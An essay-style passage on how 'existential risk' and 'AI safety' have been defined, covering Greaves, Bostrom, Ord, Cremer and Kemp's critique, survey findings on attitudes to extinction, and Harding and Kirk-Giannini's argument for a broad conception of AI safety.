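Greaves considers three ways to understand "potential". One is the value of the best future that remains possible. On this reading, a dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown would destroy no potential, because the best future would still be possible. Even extinction might destroy none, since physics allows an extremely small chance that particles will rearrange themselves into living people.

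One could instead ask how well things would go if humanity made the best choices from now on. Greaves objects that this assumption rules out many catastrophes, including lasting tyranny, that are possible only because people may choose badly.

Greaves concludes that definitions based on potential, properly understood, are equivalent to definitions based on expected value, and that it is less confusing to drop the word "potential".

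Her argument works well against the other two readings, but the third may miss the difference between lacking potential and not fulfilling it. A talented pianist who will almost certainly never practise still has potential that a person without hands lacks, though neither is likely to give a concert. Convergence Analysis similarly distinguishes between a humanity that has lost its potential and one that keeps it but never uses it well. The difference may not matter to someone choosing between policies, because the expected results could be the same, but it may matter to people who think a free society is entitled to leave some opportunities unused.

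### Doing without words like "good"

Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw some advantages in a definition that avoided value judgements altogether. Scientists wary of moral language might find it easier to use, and people with different values could apply it in the same way.

Greaves was not convinced. If the definition only describes events, people with different values can agree about which events are existential catastrophes but will disagree about how bad those are. If it also includes an evaluation, they can agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but will disagree about which events qualify. She saw no clear advantage in moving the disagreement from one question to the other.

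Greaves thinks that descriptive conditions could focus attention. Suppose a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies without successors, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, this could be as bad as extinction. But no researcher is worried about anything like this, so she adds a condition that the loss must be permanent. Under her preferred definition, an existential catastrophe permanently destroys "a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

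Greaves points out that someone who narrows the definition by adding "permanent" relies on their own beliefs about what is valuable and what is likely, although the word sounds neutral. If a reader thought a brief period of enormous suffering was a realistic danger, the added word would direct attention away from what she feared.

### Four futures under each definition

The definitions are easiest to compare when applied to the same cases. In the first scenario below, an engineered virus kills everyone in 2090. In another, a nuclear war leaves scattered villages that never recover. Another is the tyranny with a 2 per cent chance of an uprising. In the last, billions of people live in peace and good health with technology much like today's. They never settle anywhere but Earth, and die out hundreds of millions of years from now when the Sun grows too hot.

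| Definition | Early extinction | Permanent subsistence | Lasting tyranny | Contented life on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | Yes | No | No | Only if dying with the Earth is premature |
| Annihilation or lost potential (2002) | Yes | Yes | Unclear while escape is possible | Yes, a crunch |
| Premature extinction or lost desirable development (2013) | Yes | Yes | Unclear while escape is possible | Depends on what is desirable |
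| Worldwide, lasting harm to people we care about (2015) | Yes | Yes | Unclear while escape is possible | No |
| Loss of most expected value (2015 and 2023) | Yes, if the future was worth having | Yes | Yes | Depends on values and earlier prospects |
| Destroyed long-term potential (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people can't change course and could have done far better |

The definitions, apart from the one limited to extinction, mostly agree about the villages and the tyranny. They disagree most about the people who live contentedly on Earth.

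An expected-value calculation shows why. Suppose humanity had a 10 per cent chance of settling other planets, and then everyone agreed to ban it permanently. One person thinks a future in space would be 1,000 times as valuable as a contented future on Earth, which she scores as 1. For her, the expected value before the ban was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9, and the ban destroyed 99 per cent of it. Her neighbour thinks a future in space would be only 10 per cent better, and scores the two futures as 110 and 100. For him, the expected value before the ban was 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 110 = 101, and the ban destroyed about 1 per cent of it.

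*Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of research on existential risk, cites two estimates of how many people could live in the future. Carl Sagan estimated that some 500 trillion people could live if humanity survived on Earth for another ten million years. Bostrom estimated that our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people in a single century, which is 200 million times Sagan's total. Anyone who adds up the happiness of everyone who ever lives will think that staying on Earth would forgo almost all the happiness that is possible. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected this way of counting, saying that utilitarians are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

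Staying on Earth loses expected value only if humanity once had a real chance of settling space. Greaves adds that never settling space is hardly an event, though a decision that made settlement much less likely could be an existential catastrophe.

### Practical, moral or political?

Greaves judged each definition by whether it covered the cases researchers want to discuss, not by whether it matched ordinary usage. In a note, she sympathised with readers who find "existential" a strange word for disasters in which nothing stops existing, but she kept it because the field already used it. Her method resembles Carnap's explication in seeking an exact concept, and Haslanger's in asking what the concept is for, though neither she nor Bostrom in 2002 presented the work in Haslanger's terms. Fitting a definition to researchers' worries can't show whether they are worrying about the right things,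 a limit that Haslanger's critics would recognise.

Some of the aims behind these definitions are practical. Bostrom wanted to separate risks that people can manage by trial and error from those they can't, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted a concept that helps people choose between actions under uncertainty. People can share these aims without accepting any particular account of a good future, but the aims can still have side effects. The post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that the field's vocabulary turned early rules of thumb into fixed assumptions and so drew people away from calculating expected value. The eruption that removes the last 2 units shows how that could happen.

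The broad definitions also have a practical drawback. A minister who hears that the existential risk this century is 10 per cent may think there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone will die, when part of that figure covers the risk of tyranny or stagnation. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended saying "extinction risk" whenever one means extinction.

The decision to compare other losses with extinction rests on moral aims. Beard and Torres trace Bostrom's approach to total utilitarianism, the view that we should seek the greatest sum of well-being, and transhumanism, the hope that people will use technology to overcome their biological limits. His descriptions of crunches and shrieks support the link with transhumanism. The later definitions depend less on transhumanism because they let users decide what "value" or "potential" means, but they still require some view of what makes a future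 good. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the choice of that view central to their critique.

None of these definitions has an openly political aim like Haslanger's, but Bostrom drew political conclusions from his. In 2002 he argued that if a country insisted on developing a technology that would probably lead to humanity's destruction, other countries might have to attack it first. He also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that people should maximise the chance of avoiding any existential disaster, including a world government that permanently stops technological progress. His argument for force concerned the destruction of humankind, and he didn't say that anyone should use force to prevent such a government. But his rule of thumb doesn't distinguish between the two disasters, so someone who accepts it needs a further reason to treat them differently.

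## Whose values should the definition carry? The dispute since 2021

Under Bostrom's definitions, a permanent end to technological progress can belong to the same category as the death of every human being. People who expect little from further technology have no reason to accept that. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that most people probably don't share the moral views behind this classification. Both then worked in the field, Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They later published a version of the paper as a book chapter with the same title (Cremer and Kemp 2024).

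### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer and Kemp call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and think it rests on three moral views: transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Beard and Torres also see the first two behind Bostrom's work. Strong longtermism is the view that, at least in some situations, we ought to do whatever we expect to have the best effects on the very distant future.

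The three views reinforce one another. If enhanced lives could be far better than ours, and it is good to create as many of them as possible, the future could be enormously valuable. A strong longtermist will then conclude that securing this future matters more than most present concerns, and that failing to reach it would be a loss on the scale of extinction.

Bostrom's 2013 paper is their clearest example. He described four kinds of existential catastrophe, much like those in his 2002 paper, but now defined them by "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe because it never reached maturity.

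Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, like capitalism, which takes different forms in different countries. They don't claim that everyone in the field holds all three views. Some readers disliked the label because "utopian" sounds like mockery and many of the researchers it covers are far from optimistic about technology.

### What counts as potential?

Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, doesn't mention technology. He suggested that humanity first reduce the risks to a very low level, and then take a long time to work out together what its potential is. He called this second stage the "Long Reflection".

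Cremer and Kemp object that we can't protect our potential without some idea of what it is. Suppose a government is considering a ban on research that might greatly extend human life but might also lead to new weapons. Someone who thinks our potential lies in overcoming our biology may see the ban as the threat, while someone else may think it's the research. The government has to decide now, and either decision may rule out a future that people would have chosen after the Long Reflection.

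They accept Ord's point that an asteroid strike or a nuclear winter would remove so many plausibly good futures that nearly everyone has a reason to prevent it. But they doubt that this agreement extends far beyond extinction.

Cremer and Kemp also think Ord's values influence how he applies the definition. He counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and the last chapter of his book celebrates the settlement of space. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not see why a future without industry would be so terrible. In this respect they prefer Bostrom's definition, because his transhumanism is easy to see and therefore easy to reject.

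This objection applies more to Ord's examples than to his wording, since a reader with other values could keep the definition and list different catastrophes. But readers with different values would then share a definition while still disagreeing about which dangers should get funding.

Cremer and Kemp fear that the approach also limits what people are willing to do about dangerous technology. In 2019 Bostrom argued that some future invention might devastate civilisation by default, and that preventing this might require worldwide surveillance and preventive policing. He thought that giving up technological development was hardly realistic, and would be harmful enough to count as a catastrophe itself. On this view, humanity must either live with inventions that may require constant surveillance or suffer the catastrophe of stopping. The definition creates only part of this dilemma, because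 someone who counted only extinction as an existential catastrophe could still believe that a ban would never work.

### Separating the science from the ethics

Cremer and Kemp propose dividing the subject into four areas. "Extinction ethics" would ask how good or bad human extinction would be, and why. "Existential ethics" would ask what kinds of society we should want, now and in the distant future. The other two would cover the causes and likelihood of global catastrophes, and the causes and likelihood of extinction.

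For example, a volcanologist can estimate the chance of an eruption large enough to block sunlight for several years, and an agronomist can estimate how much food people could still grow. Neither needs an opinion about unborn generations. Bostrom and the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns could both use these estimates, though they disagree about why extinction would be bad. Finneron-Burns thinks it would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born, while Bostrom gives great weight to those unborn people.

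The separation would also help prevent a misunderstanding that the broad definitions make more likely. Journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk over the next hundred years as the chance of extinction.

Cremer and Kemp would also ask how much something raises the likelihood of extinction, and by what routes, instead of whether it "is" an existential risk. Climate change, for example, might never kill everyone directly, but it could contribute to wars, epidemics and failed harvests that together make extinction more likely. Cremer and Kemp would have a wider public decide which risks are worth taking, through surveys, citizens' assemblies and a more varied group of researchers.

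### A harmless division of labour?

The paper started a long online argument among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One reply was that an unrepresentative field may be harmless, because people who care about different things can each concentrate on what matters most to them. In a small town, bird lovers may run the nature reserve's committee while keen readers run the library's. Neither committee is a fair sample of the town, but both groups may get more of what they want than if the town chose each committee by lot. On this argument, it may be harmless for strong longtermists to be over-represented in existential-risk research, because people with other values are over-represented nearly everywhere else.

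Letting a group set its own aims works less well when pursuing them would affect people outside the group. A critic of the reply pointed out that policies against existential risk, such as global surveillance, could affect everybody. The defender answered that a research field can't impose such policies, because modern democracies consult many other groups before making large changes.

How reassuring this is depends on how much influence the researchers have. Cremer and Kemp note that the UN Secretary-General adopted some of the field's ideas in a report, that Boris Johnson cited Ord as prime minister, and that a think tank passes researchers' advice to the British government. They also point out that governments consult less in emergencies. The United States greatly expanded its surveillance powers by passing the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. A threat to all of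 humanity would give governments an even stronger excuse to act hastily.

Another reply was that ignoring the distant future is itself undemocratic, because future people have no vote. After the American Civil War, the Union imposed military governments on the southern states to protect the rights of Black people. That was undemocratic in one sense, but the alternative would have denied many people any say at all.

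The comparison with excluded voters fits some future people better than others. Those who will be alive in 2150 whatever we decide have an interest in clean air and peace, and someone should represent that interest. But many of the people in Bostrom's calculations will exist only if humanity settles space. We can treat them as excluded voters only if we assume that they have an interest in coming into existence, which many critics of total utilitarianism deny.

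The same defender doubted that anyone could decide how much influence a moral view should have without asking whether it is correct. Cremer and Kemp agree that popularity doesn't make a view true, but they argue that when nobody knows which view is correct, it is risky for such an important field to rely on one that few people hold.

### What people think about extinction

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people hold these values is weak. They cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a minority of consequentialists. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent of whom were men. This survey covered only members, so it doesn't show how many other people agree with the association. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many would.

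The psychologists Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested one part of the question in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using an adapted thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. These participants were then asked which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or that between 80 and 100 per cent dying. People who choose the second consider extinction uniquely bad, presumably because they see a loss in the end of humanity beyond the additional deaths.

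The researchers also tried versions in which zebras replaced the people, or the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In another version, they reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In a fourth, they told participants that, unless everyone died, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many of those who gave the expected ranking considered extinction uniquely bad.

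| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who said reducing existential risk was their most important cause. The results from the original version support Cremer and Kemp, since the field's supporters judged extinction very differently from everyone else. Schubert and colleagues suggest that much of this gap arises because most people don't think about the long term unless prompted. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely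 to consider extinction uniquely bad.

The last row shows that most people would think it very bad to lose a long and happy future. It doesn't show that they share the techno-utopian approach, because the description didn't mention enhanced bodies, space travel or enormous populations. Someone who wanted humanity to live contentedly on Earth until the Sun grew too hot could have given the same answer. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the researchers asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, as total utilitarians believe. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, only slightly on the utilitarian side of the midpoint.

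In a newer set of studies, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. In each of three samples, between 66 and 70 per cent said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and fewer than 10 per cent said it would be good. The Americans were concerned about more than the deaths themselves. The reasons they endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and the failure of a duty to protect future generations.

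Yet survey respondents didn't give preventing extinction the priority that many longtermists do. When 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, it came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in an earlier sample put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be 30 per cent for prevention to be society's top priority. In the Chinese sample, the figures were 15 and 40 per cent.

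The researchers then gave some participants a 10-to-15-minute lesson in multiplying the chance of a disaster by the harm it would do, and told them to reason this way about extinction. The lesson made no difference to how participants weighed extinction against other issues. One short lesson may not be enough to change such judgements, but the result doesn't support the idea that people would adopt the field's priorities if someone showed them the arithmetic.

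Coleman and colleagues say they didn't closely examine how much more people care about those already alive. Neither group of researchers asked whether a permanent halt to technology would be a catastrophe comparable to extinction, the judgement that Cremer and Kemp most want to challenge. The surveys show broad support for preventing extinction but don't measure what people think of the other items on Bostrom's list.

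### Who is humanity?

Even people who accept much of the field's ethics can object to its vocabulary. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* makes such an objection, though its pseudonymous author strongly favours adding up well-being across everyone who ever lives. He points out that if the whole world came to reject this way of counting, and so felt no need to settle other planets, this would count as an existential catastrophe. He thinks this biases the discussion, since a definition shouldn't make one side's success in a moral disagreement a disaster. He would ask separately how long civilisation will last and how good life in it will be.

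One commenter on the post objected to the word "humanity" and asked why the field didn't speak of "all sentient beings". Another replied with Ord's explanation that he doesn't think only humans matter, but speaks of humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who can respond to moral arguments and act on them. The first commenter wasn't satisfied, because people who hear about "the future of humanity" will think about humans even if a book explains the term on page 38. The exchange resembles the dispute over the minister who heard "global hazard" without knowing the panel's definition.

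Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, worry about who gets to speak for humanity. They were responding to Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar who in 2020 proposed "existential security" as a policy goal alongside national security. Sears drew on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting something as a threat to survival. Hobson and Corry welcomed his attempt to say clearly what security meant, but warned that the powerful might present their own interests as humanity's. Colonial powers once excluded the people they called savages from humanity. Speaking of a single endangered humanity can also hide that some people cause far more of the danger than others, and that some are far more exposed to it.

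An asteroid could kill everyone regardless of how people define the boundaries of humanity. Hobson and Corry's warning is therefore less about what extinction is than about what governments may do in the name of preventing it. The warning also applies to definitions that don't mention value, since a government could use a purely biological definition of extinction to justify the surveillance that Cremer and Kemp fear.

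Alex McLaughlin, a political theorist at the University of Exeter, raises the opposite problem, that the field's concept leaves out dangers people already describe as existential. In *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice* (2024), he observes that climate protesters constantly talk about extinction, while philosophers who write about climate justice hardly mention it. He also contrasts how longtermists and these philosophers see climate politics. The longtermist William MacAskill has written that we are making "great progress", while the philosopher Henry Shue calls the same record "shamefully and pathetically unambitious".

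McLaughlin uses "existential risk" only for threats to the survival of the human species, but he has reservations about the term. Settlers who destroyed an indigenous people's way of life also threatened that people's existence. Many indigenous groups have already suffered the massive loss of life, displacement and cultural ruin that others now fear for humanity, and they may reasonably resent the use of "existential" only for threats to all of humanity.

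### Taking values out or putting others in

Cremer and Kemp want to keep value judgements out of the study of extinction and catastrophe. The forum post similarly calls for terms that can be used without first deciding which futures are good. Both positions seem to oppose Haslanger's method, since she builds a moral concern about hierarchy into the definition of "woman".

Other critics want the vocabulary to reflect different values. The reader who preferred "all sentient beings" wants it to reflect concern for animals, and people who call the destruction of a single culture an existential risk want justice between peoples. Both follow Haslanger's method by asking what the concept should help us notice and changing it accordingly.

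Cremer and Kemp also suggest that researchers might begin existential ethics by describing the dystopias that most moral theories would reject, and they want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking. A list that a citizens' assembly drew up would still contain values, but more people would have helped choose them.

The division is also less sharp than it looks. McLaughlin calls his definition "not a moralised concept", but he chose it so that he could explore several ways in which extinction might matter to justice. A definition that included a reason why extinction is bad would have excluded some of them. He thinks the most promising is that the worst possible outcomes of climate change may help to justify certain kinds of protest. So he had a practical reason to leave out moral content, as did Cremer and Kemp, who want to stop a small group from deciding for everyone. Haslanger's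 method requires us to choose concepts for the purposes they serve, and a concept without values sometimes serves those purposes best.

### Someone has to choose the threshold

People can apply a definition without making value judgments even if choosing it required them. If the law sets the age of adulthood at eighteen, a clerk needs only a birth certificate to apply it. But the legislators who chose eighteen rather than sixteen had to weigh young people's freedom against their safety.

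"Human extinction" can be applied with almost no value judgments. Torres wrote that a definition based on the survival of our species has "objective criteria", while Bostrom's is thoroughly normative. Extinction also has a natural boundary, since either someone is alive or nobody is. Whether it includes our gradual evolution into another species is less clear, but researchers could stipulate an answer.

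"Global catastrophe" has no such boundary. Cremer and Kemp report that researchers often set the threshold at the death of about 10 per cent of the world's people, now more than 800 million. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* discusses another standard of ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage. Covid-19 probably killed more than 20 million people, which is enough to meet the second standard but far short of the first.

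No fact about the pandemic could show which threshold is right. Someone studying events that might lead to extinction has a reason to choose the higher one, while a health ministry preparing for the next pandemic has a reason to choose the lower. Even counting deaths as a share of the world's population favours some concerns over others. A disaster that killed every member of a people of 50,000 would kill less than a thousandth of 1 per cent of humanity and meet neither standard.

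Researchers who list extinction risks also need a threshold, because almost anything has some tiny chance of contributing to extinction. A list of every danger with at least a one-in-a-million chance will be much longer than one with a threshold of one in a thousand. As with the panel that labelled hazards, the right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a real danger than to study a false one.

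Definitions based on value, such as those of Greaves and Ord, also need a threshold, and people must agree on what is valuable before they can apply it. People who disagree about the 10 per cent threshold for deaths can at least agree on how many people died.

Cremer and Kemp concede that risk analysis will always be partly subjective and value-laden. Their proposal is an improvement because it requires fewer value judgements from researchers and makes the remaining ones easier to find, but it does not remove values from the definition.

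### Haslanger's questions

Haslanger would begin by asking what the concept of existential risk is for. Researchers use it for at least two things: estimating how likely certain disasters are, and deciding which disasters to prevent first. For the estimates, it is enough to consider extinction and numbers of deaths. But a foundation that can pay either for vaccines or for work against permanent tyranny has to compare a future without people to a future full of oppressed ones, and a definition limited to extinction doesn't help it choose. Cremer and Kemp's proposal would leave this comparison to existential ethics, where people would still have to argue about it.

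Haslanger would next ask whose purposes are legitimate. Cremer and Kemp's charge that the field is unrepresentative can't settle this, because her own aims were unrepresentative too. Few people in 2000 wanted a world without women, in her sense of the word, and she didn't think she needed a majority before proposing a definition. But she was offering a theory to readers who could ignore it, while existential-risk researchers advise governments about measures that could bind everyone. The more power a definition has over people, the more its users owe those people a purpose they can accept. The surveys suggest that many Americans and Chinese could accept preventing extinction, but nobody has shown the same for reaching technological maturity.

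Haslanger's last question would be whether to keep the old word. Bostrom gave "existential risk" its technical sense only in 2002, so researchers didn't change the meaning of a familiar word, as Haslanger proposed to do with "woman". Still, most people who hear that something is existential will think of survival, as the journalists did when they reported Ord's one-in-six estimate. Under the broad sense, people's fear of extinction can carry over to stagnation without an argument that the two are comparably bad, much as admiration carried over from the well-read to the sensitive when Stevenson's speaker redefined "cultured".

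Researchers could avoid this by following Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction, and by naming permanent tyranny or technological stagnation when they mean those. Total utilitarians would lose a convenient term for everything they want to prevent. They could still say that staying on Earth forever would be nearly as bad as dying out, and listeners would recognise this as a moral claim they could reject.

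## AI safety: a definition argued for by its aims, 2024 to 2026

Researchers who want to prevent harm from artificial intelligence disagree about how much of that work counts as "AI safety". Some use the term mainly for disasters that future systems might cause. Others would include work on present harms, such as a medical program that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill White patients. In *What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for the wider use. The second question in their title echoes the title of Haslanger's 2000 paper, and they explicitly adopt her ameliorative method.

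They say they aren't interested in terminology for its own sake. A field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with, what funders pay for and which experts a government consults. If people draw those boundaries badly, they may ignore someone who knows how to prevent a harm.

### Three conceptions of one field

A conception is a detailed interpretation of a more general concept. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) gives the example of justice, which nearly everyone thinks is important but groups interpret differently. It recommends separating the concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it, so that critics can reject one conception without condemning the whole field.

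Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three:

- Under the *Safety Conception*, research belongs to AI safety if and only if its aim is to prevent or reduce harm from developing and using AI.
- Under the *Catastrophic Conception*, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems.
- Under the *Engineering Conception*, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. Research belongs to it if it applies that discipline's methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are.

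| Project | Safety | Catastrophic | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring racial bias in medical risk scores | Yes | No | Only if it uses engineering methods |
| Asking whether any intelligent agent would seek power | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs to a self-driving car | Yes | Only if it helps with future catastrophes | Yes |
| Designing new ways for AI to help represent voters | No | No | No |

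The Safety Conception is broad, but it doesn't cover all ethical work on AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave many questions about power and legitimacy outside AI safety, such as what entitles a company to decide which news billions of people see, even if its choices harm nobody. They also leave out work that mainly seeks justice for people AI has already harmed.

### What researchers say and what they publish

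Harding and Kirk-Giannini use Haslanger's distinction between manifest and operative concepts. They think the Safety Conception is close to the manifest concept, which is what researchers take "AI safety" to mean. An influential research agenda of 2016, for example, described its subject as unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design. A survey by D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also defines the field by its aim of mitigating harm.

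They argue that researchers often apply a narrower concept in practice. Their evidence includes a 2024 study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who described the field's members as generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". By its own account, the Alignment Forum, a website for technical researchers, exists chiefly because powerful AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced.

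Most of this evidence consists of definitions and mission statements, which show that researchers describe their field in conflicting ways. But an operative concept should also be visible in what they do. Haslanger looked at which children Isaac's teacher marked as late. The equivalent here would be looking at which papers researchers publish.

In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They defined safety research narrowly, centring it on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Even so, only 28 of the 2,182 papers that fit this definition were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about how models work internally, how to attack them to find weaknesses, or how to train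 them to behave as intended. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* reports a separate survey in which very few safety papers dealt explicitly with extinction.

About 94 per cent of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's sample relied on automated measurements, and only 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups. The operative concept at conferences therefore looks closer to the Engineering Conception than to the other two. But a researcher may study how models work because she fears a catastrophe, and many safety researchers publish preprints and blog posts instead of conference papers.

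### The argument from two purposes

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a concept of AI safety to serve two purposes. It should explain what makes the field's central research programmes a single field, and it should help reduce harm from AI. The first purpose also guards against changing the subject.

"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" begins with projects that seem to have little in common. A philosopher asks whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, while an engineer builds a detector for unusual inputs. The Safety Conception counts both projects as AI safety because both aim to prevent harm. The Catastrophic Conception would exclude much of the engineer's work, which concerns present systems, and the Engineering Conception would exclude the philosopher's.

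Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a chatbot may produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained similar material. If only one of these counts as a safety problem, researchers may miss the common cause. They conclude that any narrower conception of AI safety would lose such connections, and that any broader one would include projects with no shared aim.

For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one conception. The argument runs as follows.

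1. In the community with the Safety Conception, funders rank projects only by how much harm they expect them to prevent. Governments consult experts according to how much they know about preventing harm.
2. With the Catastrophic Conception, funders automatically give less priority to present or smaller harms, and governments don't hear from people who understand them.
3. Some of those people could have helped with catastrophes too, because large and small harms often have similar causes.
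4. It is easier to do and assess research on systems that exist. With the Catastrophic Conception, such research counts only if someone argues that its results will apply to future systems. Two teams could run similar experiments, and only the team that made this argument would be doing safety research.
5. AI companies could also talk about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.
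6. With the Engineering Conception, funders would neglect useful work that doesn't use engineering methods.
7. Any method of choosing projects and experts other than the one in step 1 will probably prevent less harm. So the Safety Conception serves this purpose best.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that research on catastrophes would lose funding by arguing that it would lose only its automatic priority. They say funders will still put it first if it prevents more harm than other research, but they suspect that it doesn't.

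### Would a wider field prevent more harm?

Step 7 is persuasive about how funders should judge merit. If they estimate harm accurately and choose the projects that prevent the most, another method is unlikely to do better. But a definition doesn't make funders choose this way. A foundation could accept the Safety Conception and still fund whatever is fashionable. Another could keep a separate programme for catastrophic risk and fund work on bias just as generously under a different name.

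Suppose a health ministry consults only cancer specialists and neglects heart disease. It should invite some cardiologists. Redefining oncology as the study of all diseases would help only if the ministry insisted on consulting "oncologists". The term "AI safety" could restrict a discussion in a similar way, since Britain called its 2023 international meeting the AI Safety Summit, but the name didn't keep social harms off that summit's agenda. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, note that the summit's discussion paper covered bias and disruption to jobs as well as misuse and loss of control.

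The complaint in step 4 also applies to the Safety Conception. If one team studies a model's inner workings to prevent harm and another runs the same experiments out of curiosity, only the first is doing safety research by this definition. The definition may exclude fewer people, though, because more researchers want to prevent harm.

A greater difficulty is that funders may estimate harm badly. Suppose one project will certainly prevent 10 units of harm. Another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would do 100,000 units of harm, so it prevents 100 units on average. A funder who knows these figures should choose the second. But she has no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the chance. If she puts it at 1 in 100,000, she will expect the second project to prevent only 1 unit on average and will choose the first.

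A separate budget for catastrophic risk would protect work on that risk from a funder who underestimates it. The budget would waste money if enthusiasts had overestimated the risk, for example by putting a 1-in-100,000 chance at 1 in 1,000. Whether a wider field prevents more harm therefore depends partly on whether funders are more likely to underestimate or overestimate catastrophic risk. Present systems are easier to study, which gives some reason to fear that funders will underestimate it.

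There are other reasons for keeping fields separate. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) want safety and ethics researchers to work on shared problems, such as finding out how machines reason, but they don't insist on merging the communities, because separate groups can pursue lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis might dilute. The physicist Max Tegmark has argued more bluntly for putting extinction first, because no other issue will matter once we are all extinct. His argument helps to justify a separate field only if that field's research makes extinction less likely.

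### Does the definition direct money and attention?

The second purpose assumes that the definition affects what gets done. Safety and ethics researchers do tend to work apart. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborations were between researchers in the same category. But they sorted researchers using lists of safety and ethics keywords, and about half of those with at least two papers had written on topics from both lists.

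Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model assess how far 3,555 safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field, and it classed 95 per cent as disengaged. But someone writing about bias in mortgage lending may have no reason to mention runaway AI, so leaving out the other field isn't always a refusal to engage with it. Neither study can show that a definition caused the separation, since researchers also differ in their training, methods and sources of funding.

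Critics of work on existential risk often say that it draws money, talent and attention away from present harms. Silva and Oduro's counts of papers at these conferences give this only limited support. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, while ethics papers stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. However, paper counts are poor evidence of who gets money or advises ministers.

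AI companies' policies provide more direct evidence. Many companies publish lists of dangers that would require them to add safeguards or halt work. According to Silva and Oduro, most of these policies cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not discrimination. The chip maker Nvidia is an exception, because its policy sends cases of unlawful discrimination "at scale" to an ethics committee. The choice of harms therefore does affect what a company must do. But the other companies may have left out discrimination because they already considered it less urgent, and a new definition of "AI safety" wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

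The strongest support for Harding and Kirk-Giannini comes from a few papers about safety measures that cause harm. Researchers have found, for example, that filters for toxic language can harm speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro report that these researchers presented their results as ethics research, although people who design such filters for safety reasons clearly need to read the results too.

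Work on fairness shows what a better test might look like. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) use conceptual engineering to choose between definitions of fairness for AI systems. One definition requires a lending program to approve the same share of applicants from every group. Another requires equal false positive rates, so that applicants who wouldn't repay are equally likely to be approved in every group. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, lending under the first definition could harm a disadvantaged group by giving its members loans they couldn't repay, while lending under the second avoided this.

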